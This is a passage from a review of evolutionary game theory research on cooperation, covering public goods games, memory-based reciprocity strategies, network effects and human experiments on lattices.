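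Cooperation cannot succeed on such a star in the pairwise donation game. If the hubs of two such stars are joined and players add up their payoffs, selection favours cooperation in the public goods game at any r above 1. Being favoured by selection is a weak standard, but the result shows that cooperation is possible at low r on some networks, even when players have no memory.

### Withholding contributions from a group

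In pairwise games, players with partner-specific memory can stop cooperating with a defector and keep cooperating with everyone else. Contributors to a public good usually can't single out a defector this way. In a group of five with r = 3, where four players contribute and one defects, a contributor who withholds one unit takes 0.6 units from the defector and 0.6 from each of the other three contributors.

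| Contributors in the group | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If one of the four contributors withholds its payment to punish the defector, the defector loses 0.6, but so does each of the other three contributors. Three quarters of the harm therefore falls on players who did nothing wrong. The retaliator gains 0.4, as a free-rider would, and anyone who only counts contributions cannot tell the two apart. If the other three respond in the same way, cooperation ends. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) attributes the limited power of conditional cooperation in groups to this inability to target defectors.

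In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) found a similar limit on what one player can control in a repeated group game. A player can fix the total payoff of all the others only if the group is small or the multiplication factor is low. Even then, the player cannot use control over the total to single out a defector.

On a lattice, players can limit the harm if they decide separately for each group whether to contribute. A defector's neighbour shares two of its five groups with the defector, so it can withhold its contributions from those two and keep contributing to the other three. Withholding still hurts the six other players in the shared groups, but it leaves cooperation elsewhere intact.

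### Conditional contributors on a lattice

In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) studied conditional cooperators, who contribute to a group only if at least j of the other four members are also conditional cooperators. With j = 0 they always contribute, and with j = 4 they withhold their contribution if even one other member is a defector. Players imitate one another with noise K = 0.5.

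The critical value was 3.748 for unconditional cooperators, and it fell with each increase in j. When unconditional cooperators, defectors and the most cautious type (j = 4) each started with a third of the lattice, the defectors died out even as r approached 1.

A single defector on a lattice of cooperators shows why. Against unconditional contributors at r = 1.05, the defector earns 4.2 from its five groups, while each of its neighbours earns −0.17. Against players with j = 4, the defector's five groups stop producing, so it earns nothing. Each neighbour still belongs to three groups without a defector and earns 3(r − 1), or 0.15. The neighbours earn more than the defector at every r above 1, just as reciprocators do in the pairwise game at every temptation. But at K = 0.5, a lead of 0.15 gives a player only a 57 percent chance of passing on its strategy in a comparison, so defectors disappear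 slowly.

Szolnoki and Perc estimated the thresholds by comparing two players on either side of a stepped border between cooperators and defectors. The cooperator belongs to one full group of contributors that the defector is not part of, which is worth r. It contributes to 5 − j groups altogether, so it is ahead if

r > 5 − j

This gives thresholds of 4, 3, 2 and 1 as j rises from 1 to 4. The estimate is rough, since it gives 5 instead of 3.748 for unconditional cooperators, but it explains why caution helps. In the simulations, cautious players at the border stopped contributing and formed a thin layer around the defectors. They still earned income from groups further inside, and the enclosed areas of defectors gradually shrank.

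When all types were present at a very low r, defectors first eliminated the less cautious cooperators and then lost to those with j = 4. At r = 4.5, every cooperative type outlasted the defectors. The remaining players then contributed all the time, so only chance determined which type took over.

These results depend on the lattice, where players with j = 4 can form groups with only each other. In a well-mixed population, almost every group contains a defector, so these players hardly ever contribute.

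Conditional cooperators respond to the other members' types, which they recognise without error, rather than to past moves, so they need no memory. Szolnoki and Perc describe this as responding to a signal of willingness to cooperate. In the model, unconditional defectors never send a false signal. If they could, they would collect contributions from cautious players, who would have no record of which players had sent false signals before.

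Players could use past contributions instead of the signal, but a strictly cautious strategy would then be fragile. Suppose five players each contribute only if all four others did in the previous round. If one of them defects by accident, the others defect in the next round. The player who made the mistake contributes once more, sees that nobody else did, and then stops too. Nobody contributes again until further mistakes happen to restore cooperation.

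### All-or-none strategies in repeated groups

*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) describes a strategy that recovers from such mistakes. The study used a well-mixed population of 100, not a lattice. Randomly formed groups played repeated games, and each player's move depended on the total number of contributions in the previous round. In groups of five, this allows 128 strategies when the opening move is counted as part of the strategy.

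Earlier studies had considered players who contribute if at least a certain number did so in the last round. When Pinheiro and colleagues allowed all strategies, all-or-none did best. Players using it contribute only if everybody or nobody contributed in the last round. With two players, this is win-stay lose-shift. Larger groups recover from an accidental defection in the same way, since everyone defects for one round and then all contribute again.

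The pattern emerged in groups of 2 to 10 players who made the wrong move 5 percent of the time and played 25 rounds on average. In groups of five, the two rules for unanimous rounds persisted with error rates of up to 20 percent. At higher error rates, players also contributed after nearly unanimous rounds. Unconditional contributors could not easily spread by chance, because all-or-none players exploited them after a mistake. All-or-none players did better than defectors only when there were enough of them, but a higher multiplication factor lowered the number needed.

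Cooperation remained high in long five-player games at multiplication factors (r) of 4, 3 and 2, but it would be harder to sustain at much lower values. In a group with one constant defector, the four all-or-none players contribute every second round, because they try again after each round in which everyone defected. The defector therefore earns an average of 2r/5 per round, while each member of a group without defectors earns r − 1. Defectors do better when r is below 5/3, which corresponds to a temptation of 2, the same limit as for win-stay lose-shift in well-mixed pairs.

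### Group size and longer memory

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, asked whether remembering more rounds helps cooperation, also in a well-mixed population. Players remember how often they and the others contributed over the last m rounds, but not who contributed. Stewart and Plotkin calculated what share of cooperative strategies can resist every non-cooperative invader. Relative to the corresponding share for defecting strategies, this share rose with memory length and fell with group size.

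A longer memory lets players detect and punish rare defections. Punishment greatly reduces a defector's payoff in a cooperative group, whereas a rare cooperator among defectors has little to lose from it. Some strategies that remember only one round can already resist any invader, but longer memory makes stable cooperative strategies more common, so they evolve more often.

Stewart and Plotkin then let memory length evolve in a population of 10 players, with a multiplication factor of 1.2. In games between two players, memory grew longer and cooperators replaced the defectors who dominated at first. When all 10 played in one group, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defectors stayed dominant.

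In this comparison, the temptation to defect changes along with group size. With the same multiplication factor, the equivalent temptation is 3 for two players and 5.4 for ten, so the larger group also faces a harsher dilemma. A group that includes the whole population is also an extreme case. Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation is easier to sustain when the population is much larger than the group. A lattice has many small groups in a large population, which looks favourable to cooperation, but Stewart and Plotkin's model has no spatial structure.

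### Recent lattice models

Few lattice studies of public goods games let contributions depend on what group members did in earlier rounds, so there is less evidence on memory than for pairwise games. Sun and colleagues' 2025 theory covers strategies of any memory length on networks, but each game in their model is between two linked players.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, give players a record of past behaviour, but the players' moves remain unconditional. On a 50 by 50 lattice, neighbours score each player every round, positively for contributing and negatively for defecting, and the scores build up into a reputation. Part of each pot is divided equally and the rest according to the latest scores. Reputation affects copying because the income of players with an above-average reputation counts for more.

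When groups divided the whole pot equally, cooperation appeared only above about r = 3.4, even though reputation still affected copying. When they divided 40 percent of it by score, cooperation appeared from about r = 2, which corresponds to a temptation of 1.6. The lowest-scoring member gets none of that 40 percent, and its share goes to the others. Dividing by score can therefore penalise a defector without hurting contributors, whereas withholding a contribution hurts defectors and contributors alike.

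## How much is due to memory and how much to the lattice

The lattice simulations of 2011 and 2014 gave reciprocators two advantages. They remembered their partners' moves, and they met and copied only a few neighbours. In 2025 Sun and colleagues published a formula that separates the effects of these advantages for repeated donation games on any network.

The formula assumes death-birth updating, weak selection and rare mutations. Neighbours play a long repeated game before anyone changes strategy, and a mutation gives a player a random strategy from a fixed set. More than half of all moves are then cooperative if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds

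(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L)

The network coefficient τ is the ratio that players with fixed moves would need on the same network. (Qin and colleagues used the same letter for an unrelated memory factor.) On a large network where everyone has four neighbours, τ is about 4, in line with the b/c > k rule. The indicator L depends on the available strategies, the length of the games and the frequency of mistakes, but not on the network. In endless games without mistakes, L is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and 529/239 (about 2.21) for deterministic memory-one strategies.

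In a well-mixed population of N players, τ is −(N − 1). Because this is negative, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation among players with fixed moves. Selection would instead favour spite, where players reduce their own payoff to harm others.

| Strategies | b/c needed, four neighbours | Equivalent temptation | b/c needed, well-mixed, N = 100 | Equivalent temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
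| Fixed moves | 4 | 1.33 | none is enough | none |
| Reactive | 2.33 | 1.75 | 5.26 | 1.24 |
| Memory-one | 1.59 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 1.80 |

Turning the formula upside down shows how the two influences combine. The highest cost-to-benefit ratio at which at least half of all moves are cooperative is

(1/τ + 1/L) / (1 + 1/(τL))

The network contributes 1/τ, which is 0.25 with four neighbours. Memory contributes 1/L, which is 0.20 for strategies that remember only the partner's last move (reactive) and 0.45 for those that remember both players' last moves (memory-one). The denominator is only slightly above 1 in these cases, so the combined contribution is close to the sum of the two. By this measure, reactive memory contributes slightly less than a four-neighbour lattice, and memory-one contributes almost twice as much as the lattice. With eight neighbours, the network's contribution falls to 0.125.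 It disappears as τ becomes very large, whether positive or negative, which leaves L as the threshold.

The difference is clearest on dense networks. If N players have k neighbours each and the network looks the same from every site, τ equals k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which is negative when players are linked to more than half the population. Sun and colleagues checked their theory with simulations of 50 players with an average of 10 or 30 links. On regular networks of this size, τ is about 16 with 10 links and about −144 with 30, so players with fixed moves need a ratio of about 16 in the first case, and no ratio is high enough in the second. The ratio that memory-one players need rises only from 2.0 to 2.24.

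Memory does not restore cooperation on every network. Reactive strategies fail when τ is between −5 and −1, as it is in a well-mixed population of up to six players, because a player in such a small group gains a lot by lowering others' payoffs.

### Where the value of L comes from

To see what L measures, one can compare the strategies two at a time. For each pair, let A be how much more often the first strategy cooperates with its own kind than the second does with its own kind. Let B be how much more often the first cooperates with the second than the second does with the first. Adding up A² over all pairs gives V, and adding up A × B gives W. Under weak selection with rare mutations,

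L = (V + W)/(V − W)

When players' moves are fixed, the only two strategies to compare are always cooperate and always defect, with A = B = 1. V then equals W, L is infinite and the threshold is τ. Memory helps when A is large and B is small, that is, when a strategy maintains cooperation among its own kind without letting the other strategy exploit it.

The deterministic reactive set has eight strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat, each opening with either cooperation or defection. An anti-tit-for-tat player does the opposite of what its partner just did, so when two of them play each other, half of their moves are cooperative.

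| Pairs, endless game without mistakes | Number of pairs | A | B | Sum of A² | Sum of A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate and always defect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat and a strategy with a different level of cooperation among its own kind, apart from anti-tit-for-tat | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat and a fixed move | 8 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

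In the remaining pairs A is zero. The totals are 12 and 8, so L = 20/4 = 5.

Sun and colleagues found that this advantage vanishes if players make any mistakes. This follows from the same table. In an endless game, mistakes, however rare, eventually erase the effect of the opening move. Two tit-for-tat players then cooperate half the time, whether they opened with cooperation or defection. V falls to 8 while W stays at 8, so L becomes infinite and the threshold returns to τ.

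This result is fragile because it depends on including anti-tit-for-tat. Without that strategy, the totals are 9 and 4 in a game without mistakes, which gives L = 2.6, and 6 and 4 with very rare mistakes, which gives L = 5. Mistakes then weaken the reactive strategies but don't make them useless. Weak selection keeps every strategy in the set nearly equally common, so a strategy that few people would expect to meet influences L as much as tit-for-tat does. The sudden jump also requires endless games, because the opening move still matters in a game that usually ends before the first mistake.

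### What the threshold measures

Under weak selection, payoffs hardly matter, so all strategies are about equally common and roughly half of all moves are cooperative at any temptation. Memory-one players on the four-neighbour network cooperate slightly more than half the time below a temptation of 2.71 and slightly less above it, but cooperation does not die out. This threshold therefore cannot be compared with the critical temptation of 1.07 at which unconditional cooperators disappear under noisy imitation, or with the near-complete cooperation that Vukov found among memory-one players up to b = 2.

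Mistakes can make memory harmful. For deterministic memory-one strategies, L is positive when mistakes are rare but becomes negative as they become more common. If L were −10, the ratio needed on the four-neighbour network would rise to 6.5, compared with 4 for players without memory. Sun and colleagues conclude that reactive strategies are more robust in noisy conditions. In endless games, deterministic reactive strategies have an infinite L, so this robustness means only that their memory does no harm. When players can also use intermediate probabilities, L rises steadily with the error rate for both kinds of strategy.

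Longer games help memory-one players throughout, but deterministic reactive strategies have their lowest L when games last about ten rounds on average. This advantage over endless games is slight. Repeating the pair comparison for shorter games without mistakes gives an L of 8.5 for two rounds and 4.9 for ten, compared with 5 for endless games. Reactive strategies also do better than memory-one strategies in short games, because memory-one strategies need more rounds to benefit from their extra information.

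### Remembering more than one round

In endless games without mistakes, L falls further as players remember more rounds, and it falls more if they remember their own moves as well as their partner's. If L reached 1, more than half of all moves would be cooperative on any network whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. When games are short, however, players who remember one round do better than those who remember two or three.

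These results seem to conflict with Press and Dyson's 2012 finding that a player with a longer memory gains nothing from it against a given opponent with a shorter one. Sun and colleagues reply that the benefit arises in the evolving population, not in a single contest. A strategy's spread depends partly on how well it does against other players using it, and two players with long memories can do things together that neither could do with a partner whose memory is shorter.

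Nowak recalls an earlier result that a strategy can sustain full cooperation at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.2, which corresponds to a temptation of b = 6, if it remembers five rounds. The arithmetic resembles that for win-stay lose-shift. Suppose players respond to any break in cooperation with k rounds of mutual defection and then cooperate again. A constant defector exploits them once every k + 1 rounds and earns b/(k + 1) per round, while partners who cooperate earn 1. Constant defection therefore earns no more than cooperation as long as b is at most k + 1. Win-stay lose-shift waits one round, so it withstands constant defection up to b = 2. Waiting five rounds is enough for b = 6, and b = 20 would require 19.

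A memory-one player can produce the same average delay by cooperating with a small probability x after mutual defection. This is safe against constant defectors if x is below 1/(b − 1), or 1/19 at b = 20. But two such players resume cooperating only when both try in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds on average. Players who can count to 19 resume cooperating together after 19 rounds.

In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) looked for every cooperative strategy of this kind among players who respond only to their co-player's last n moves. They call a strategy a partner if it never defects first and no opponent, however long its memory, can earn more against it than by always cooperating. To identify partners, they needed to check only opponents who repeat a fixed pattern of moves. In the donation game with two rounds of memory, it is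 enough to check constant defection and alternation between cooperation and defection.

The condition is simplest for players who count the partner's defections and ignore their order. After k defections in the last n rounds, a partner may cooperate with a probability of at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b)

A single defection saves the cost c. The other player then remembers it for n rounds, and in each of them the defector's chance of receiving the benefit b is lower by c/(nb). The expected loss is c, so the defector gains nothing. Longer memory lets players spread the same retaliation over more rounds. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.5, a player with one round of memory may forgive half of all defections. With three rounds, it may cooperate five times in six after a single defection, but only half the time after three in a row.

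Longer memory helps because, as n grows, the share of possible strategies that are partners rises relative to the share that sustain mutual defection, so a random mutation is more likely to land near a partner strategy. It does not make these players more lenient overall, because the total retaliation stays the same. In simulated well-mixed populations of 100 with rare mutations, Glynatsi and colleagues found more cooperation as memory rose from one to three rounds. The gain was much smaller when players could only count defections, so the order of moves matters. The players that evolved usually retaliated at once rather than a round later, which made them more resilient because their cooperation was never quite perfectly reliable.

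Longer memories also did well in a much more varied contest. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) matched 164 strategies, including classic ones and others they had trained by artificial evolution, in evolving populations. Strategies with long memories and complicated rules outperformed many that do well in a contest between two players.

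### Memory without a lattice

How much cooperation memory produces without a lattice depends on the population as well as the strategy set. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) studies a well-mixed population of 100 with rare mutations, endless games and mistakes in 1 percent of moves. It compares reactive strategies with memory-one strategies and, within each type, deterministic rules with rules that allow any probability.

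With deterministic reactive strategies, the population cycled. Tit-for-tat can invade constant defectors, with a 1.3 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent if luck alone decided. But a mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of retaliation, so unconditional cooperators replace them, and defectors then replace the cooperators. The first step is the slowest, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns no more than they do and needs a second one to gain an advantage. In one example, the population therefore consisted of constant defectors 62 percent of the time.

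This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that mistakes remove the advantage of deterministic reactive strategies, but here anti-tit-for-tat contributes little to the effect. Baek and colleagues note that leaving it out would change the dynamics only slightly. At their selection strength, players quickly abandon such a poor strategy.

Being able to forgive at random helps reactive players when the cost of cooperating is low relative to its benefit. Among reactive strategies under weak selection, evolution most favoured a generous one up to a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1/4 (a temptation of 1.33) and constant defection above 2/5 (a temptation of 1.67).

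Memory-one strategies do better because win-stay lose-shift players exploit unconditional cooperators after a mistake, which stops the cooperators from spreading. With strong selection and low costs, deterministic win-stay lose-shift players made up almost the entire population. They lost this position near a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1/2, the usual limit for win-stay lose-shift in well-mixed populations (b = 2). Allowing strategies to cooperate with any probability did not help at low costs, because it let in near-copies of win-stay lose-shift that recovered more slowly from mistakes or were easier for defectors to exploit.

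Baek and colleagues found that a variant of win-stay lose-shift was the most favoured memory-one strategy up to a ratio of about 0.45. Memory-one strategies also contribute about 0.45 in Sun and colleagues' formula. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the first number relates to the most favoured strategy and the second to the overall level of cooperation. Both still imply a limit a little below b = 2 for small populations with rare mutations.

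The limit depends on which mutants appear and how often players make mistakes, so it is not inherent to memory-one strategies. When Baek and colleagues made mutants more likely to have probabilities close to 0 or 1, cooperation rose a little. When they also cut mistakes from one move in a hundred to one in ten thousand, it rose considerably at intermediate costs. Suppose reciprocators at b = 20 forgive one defection in twenty, about the highest rate they can sustain. If they mistakenly answer one cooperative move in a hundred with defection, they cooperate with one another 83 percent of the time. With one such mistake in ten thousand, the figure rises to 99.8 percent.

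### Large populations with frequent mutation

Nowak extended this line of work in 2026 with a well-mixed population in which mutations are common. In every generation, each player plays an endless repeated game with a few randomly chosen others, usually about two. It then adopts a random strategy with probability μ. Otherwise, it compares its earnings with another player's under the Fermi rule. Each probability in a new strategy has a one in three chance of being within 0.0001 of 0, a one in three chance of being within 0.0001 of 1, and otherwise takes any value in between.

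At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95 (a temptation of 20), populations of memory-one players switch between long periods of cooperation and defection. Nowak counts a population as cooperative from when 90 percent of moves are cooperative until that share drops below 70 percent. With 1,000 players and strong selection (β = 100), the population was cooperative more than 90 percent of the time when the mutation rate μ was between about 0.0003 and 0.04. Outside this intermediate range, cooperation became much less common.

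Populations of 100 often failed to cooperate. In simulations with memory-two strategies at a slightly higher temptation of 21, the median level of cooperation was 54 percent for 100 players, 97 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 10,000. Harsher games require larger populations. At a ratio of 0.99 (a temptation of 100), memory-one players failed to cooperate in populations below about 2,500 but reached 91 percent cooperation in a population of 100,000. The highest ratio with mostly cooperative play was 0.997 (a temptation of 333), and cooperation collapsed at 0.998.

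Mutation shortens the periods of defection. Defectors persist until mutation produces enough players similar to tit-for-tat to invade them as a group. When mutations were rare, this took around 100,000 generations, but at a mutation rate of about 0.005 it took a few hundred.

Mutation also affects how long cooperation lasts, and population size is decisive here. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators gradually become too lenient. While everybody cooperates, no player has to respond to defection, so a player who would forgive everything earns as much as a careful reciprocator, and the lenient strategy can spread by chance. Once enough players cooperate unconditionally, a defector can take over.

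Nowak attributes the stability of large populations to a diverse community of strategies that slows this drift. If 1 percent of a player's partners always defect, an unconditional cooperator at b = 20 earns 1 from each of the others and loses 19 to each defector, an average of 0.80 per partner. A reciprocator who has stopped cooperating with the defectors averages 0.99. This suggests that the steady arrival of defectors puts lenient strategies at a disadvantage before they can spread.

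In a population of 100, the same supply of mutants does more harm than good to established cooperation, because chance has a larger influence and a few newcomers make up a large part of the population. Nowak found that more frequent mutation only shortened the cooperative periods in this smaller population. With 1,000 players and moderately strong selection (β = 10), cooperative periods lasted longest at a mutation rate of about 0.0003. They then lasted about 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation.

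Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had already found in 2023 that mutation can help reciprocity, but their populations had at most 200 players. Mutation does not always help. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that changing the mutation rate, the players' memory or their replacement rate could switch evolution between cooperation and defection.

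Nowak's mutations also differ from the copying errors that reduced cooperation in Vukov's lattice model. At μ = 0.01, one player in a hundred gets an entirely new strategy in each generation, and the rest copy strategies exactly. This kind of variation sustains reciprocators, while Vukov's copying errors gradually weaken them.

Nowak's result depends on accurate play and on which new strategies appear. Cooperation fell greatly when new strategies were no longer biased toward extreme probabilities. Some games also failed to reach the best outcome when players deviated from their strategies about 1 percent of the time. Selection must be strong but not extreme, because a population that almost never copies a less successful player cannot easily escape defection.

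Even with these conditions, the result changes the comparison between memory and the lattice. Sun and colleagues' formula puts the limit on the cost-to-benefit ratio at about 0.44 for memory-one players in a well-mixed population of 100. Nowak's much larger populations passed 0.99 with the same amount of memory and no lattice. Memory's contribution therefore depends heavily on population size, mutation and the strength of selection, so it is not a fixed amount to which the lattice adds its own. Sun and colleagues hold these conditions at values that suit their mathematics.

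Remembering one's own payoffs is less effective at sustaining cooperation without a lattice. *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (Di, Guan and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 players. Each player keeps a running estimate of what cooperation and defection have earned it, usually chooses the better one, and never copies anyone. Cooperation rose and fell in regular waves, but only if each player met enough others per round for its payoff to reflect the whole population's behavior. With fewer partners, nearly everybody defected.

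### When small groups get in the way

If large populations favour reciprocity, dividing a population into small groups could work against it. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) tests this with deterministic memory-one strategies. Players play repeated games with everyone in their own group. They mostly copy members of that group and only occasionally copy outsiders.

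Groups help cooperation spread, because players in cooperative groups earn more and outsiders copy them. But cooperation first has to take hold inside a group, and small groups hinder this by favouring what Murase and colleagues call rivals, strategies that never earn less than their opponent. Constant defection and tit-for-tat are both rivals. In a group of two, each player's only competitor is its partner, so lowering the partner's income by one unit is worth as much as earning one more. In a large group, harming one partner hardly changes how a player compares with the rest.

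Which effect is stronger depends on the benefit of cooperation. Populations divided into groups cooperated more than well-mixed populations of the same size when the benefit was small, but less when it was large. Well-mixed populations already do well at large benefits because win-stay lose-shift is stable once the benefit is at least twice the cost, and dividing them only makes it harder for that strategy to become established.

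The same opposition exists on a lattice, where players also compete with the neighbours they play against. Lattice neighbourhoods overlap, however, so a successful strategy can spread without a rare outsider copying it. In Sun and colleagues' theory, players with memory need a lower benefit on a network than in a well-mixed population of the same size if τ is above 1 or below −(N − 1). Dense regular networks meet the second condition, but the gain is small. With 50 players and 30 links each, memory-one players need a ratio of 2.24, compared with 2.30 in a well-mixed population. Structure therefore helps reciprocators most when the network is sparse and temptation is high, provided that the whole population is not too small.

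### Recognising opponents or reciprocating

Memory may support cooperation without a lattice, and players may need to remember only whom they are dealing with, not past moves. Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel argue for the role of recognition in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their model, cooperation can evolve because players treat different opponents differently.

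Cooperation does not always evolve. BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a news release, describes two of the simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One suddenly became almost fully cooperative and stayed that way even though selfish mutants kept appearing, while the other collapsed into defection. This looks more like Nowak's small populations, where either outcome can persist for a long time, than like a steady advantage for cooperation.

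Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which publicises the work, presents it as an alternative to reciprocity, saying that cooperation does not require reputation or repeated favours. The paper's claim is narrower. It rules out "explicit reciprocal arrangements", but it requires players to recognise opponents consistently over multiple encounters and allows them to respond to an opponent's patterns of behaviour as well as its appearance.

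Treating opponents differently cannot sustain cooperation by itself. Let x_ij be the probability that player i cooperates with player j. In the donation game, i earns bx_ji − cx_ij from j, so i gains by lowering x_ij unless this also lowers x_ji. For cooperation to last, something must therefore connect how i treats j with how j treats i. If j responds to what i has done, the connection is reciprocity, even if nobody programmed a rule such as tit-for-tat. If j responds only to how i looks, cooperation can last only as long as appearance predicts behaviour reasonably well.

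*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) studies a model in which players recognize each other by appearance alone. A cooperator helps another player with a probability that depends on both players' observable traits, and a defector never helps. Past moves have no effect, so a defector receives as much help as a cooperator with the same traits, however often the players have met. Reciprocators would stop helping the defector after the first round or two.

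That difference suggests testing whether players in Morozov and Feigel's model change how they treat a familiar opponent that starts to defect but keeps its appearance. If they do, the model is a form of direct reciprocity with less specific rules. Otherwise, its cooperators are as vulnerable as those in the trait-based model to defectors that look like cooperators. Because the paper allows responses to both appearance and behaviour, its mechanism overlaps with reciprocity and is not a clear alternative to it.

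Memory blurs the boundary too, because players can use moves to identify one another. Some of the strategies that Knight and colleagues trained evolved a handshake, a particular series of moves by which they recognised their own kind, and the strategies that best resisted invasion relied on it. Baek and colleagues found a simpler case among memory-one strategies. Under weak selection at intermediate costs, evolution favoured players who cooperate only after a partner has exploited them. These players behave like constant defectors against nearly every other strategy, but when they play each other, a mistaken act of cooperation can start a long run of one-sided help. They use their memory of the last round mainly to tell who the partner is, and they cooperate far less than reciprocators do.

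## People and learning machines on lattices

Most of the simulated players described so far, with or without memory, acquired their strategies by copying others who earned more. People remember what their neighbours did and decide whether to copy anyone, so several research groups have put volunteers on virtual lattices and let them play as they liked.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, followed Nowak and May's model as closely as they could. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 by 13 lattice. Each student played the weak dilemma with eight neighbours, choosing one move per round for all of them. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents per game and exploiting a cooperator paid 10, so the temptation was b = 1.43. After every round, players saw their neighbours' moves and earnings. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 rounds in which the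 computer reshuffled everyone each round, and 58 more rounds with fixed neighbours.

Cooperation started above 50 percent in the first part and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It started at 32 percent in the third part and levelled off sooner. Both times it ended close to the roughly 20 percent that Grujić and colleagues observed when neighbours were reshuffled. When they simulated unconditional imitation on the same lattice with the same payoffs, either nearly everyone cooperated in the end or nobody did, depending on how the simulation started.

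More than 70 percent of the students' moves matched what a player copying the best-earning neighbour would have done. But many matches happen by chance when there are only two possible moves, and randomly rearranging the players on the lattice produced about as many matches. In the questionnaires afterwards, nobody mentioned copying the best-earning neighbour.

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) repeated the test with 1,229 people and the same temptation. They put 625 players on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a scale-free network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell quickly from about 60 percent to 40 and then slowly to about 30, with nearly identical curves on both networks. The size of the payoff differences that players saw did not predict their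 next moves.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues contrast this result with the high cooperation that simulations predict, but that prediction depends on the update rule. Under noisy imitation on a lattice with four neighbours, unconditional cooperators die out at a temptation of about 1.07, so 30 percent cooperation at 1.43 is more than that model predicts. The experiment was also a weaker test of the effect of hubs than it appears, because players saw their neighbours' earnings adjusted for the number of links, and simulated hubs lose most of their influence when players compare average payoffs instead of totals.

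### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues found that most of the students responded to how many neighbours had just cooperated, and that this response depended on their own last move. In the third part, players who had just cooperated were more than 50 percent likely to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. They classed 91 of the 169 players in the third part as moody conditional cooperators, 69 as constant or frequent defectors, and 9 as constant or frequent cooperators.

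Like a memory-one strategy, the moody rule uses both sides' last moves. The strategies that evolved in Vukov's simulations nearly always returned to cooperation after exploiting a neighbour, whereas moody players tend to go on defecting. A single defection can therefore start a much longer run of defection, which affects every neighbour.

A short calculation shows why a lattice makes little difference to such players. Let c be the share of players who cooperate, and let x be the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours. Suppose that players cooperate with probability 0.4 + 0.3x after cooperating and 0.15 after defecting. These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the pattern just described. Cooperation is steady when

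c = c(0.4 + 0.3x) + 0.15(1 − c)

The network affects this equation only through x. If cooperators do not cluster, x equals c and the solution is about 22 percent on any network. In the first part of the experiment, the few committed cooperators had no neighbours of their own type. In the third part they had 1.33 on average, compared with 0.39 expected by chance, but there were only nine committed cooperators. The payoffs do not appear in the equation, so the temptation matters only if it changes how people respond.

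*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reports the same result from simulations with a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody players, in which cooperation was equally high in a well-mixed population and on very different networks. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared many update rules and found that networks did not help cooperation under any of those that ignore neighbours' payoffs. Myopic best response among players with fixed moves, from earlier work, is one such rule. The benefit of a lattice in simulations thus depends on players copying successful neighbours, which the people in these two experiments do not seem to have done.

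### Changing the benefit and the number of neighbours

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had failed because they used the wrong payoffs. They placed people on rings and tested the b/c > k rule, which theorists had derived for players with fixed moves. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. Participants again chose one move for all their neighbours.

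In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit of six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high and stable when neighbours were fixed, but declined when positions changed every round. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6. Three of the nine combinations satisfied the rule: two neighbours with a ratio of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a ratio of 6. On the normalised scale, ratios of 4 and 6 correspond to temptations of only 1.33 and 1.2.

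Taken together, these three groups had stable cooperation in the second half of the game, while cooperation kept falling in the other six. Cooperators also clustered in the three groups, and defectors there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Players who had cooperated and had only cooperative neighbours switched to defection 5.1 percent of the time in these groups, compared with 14.1 percent in the other six.

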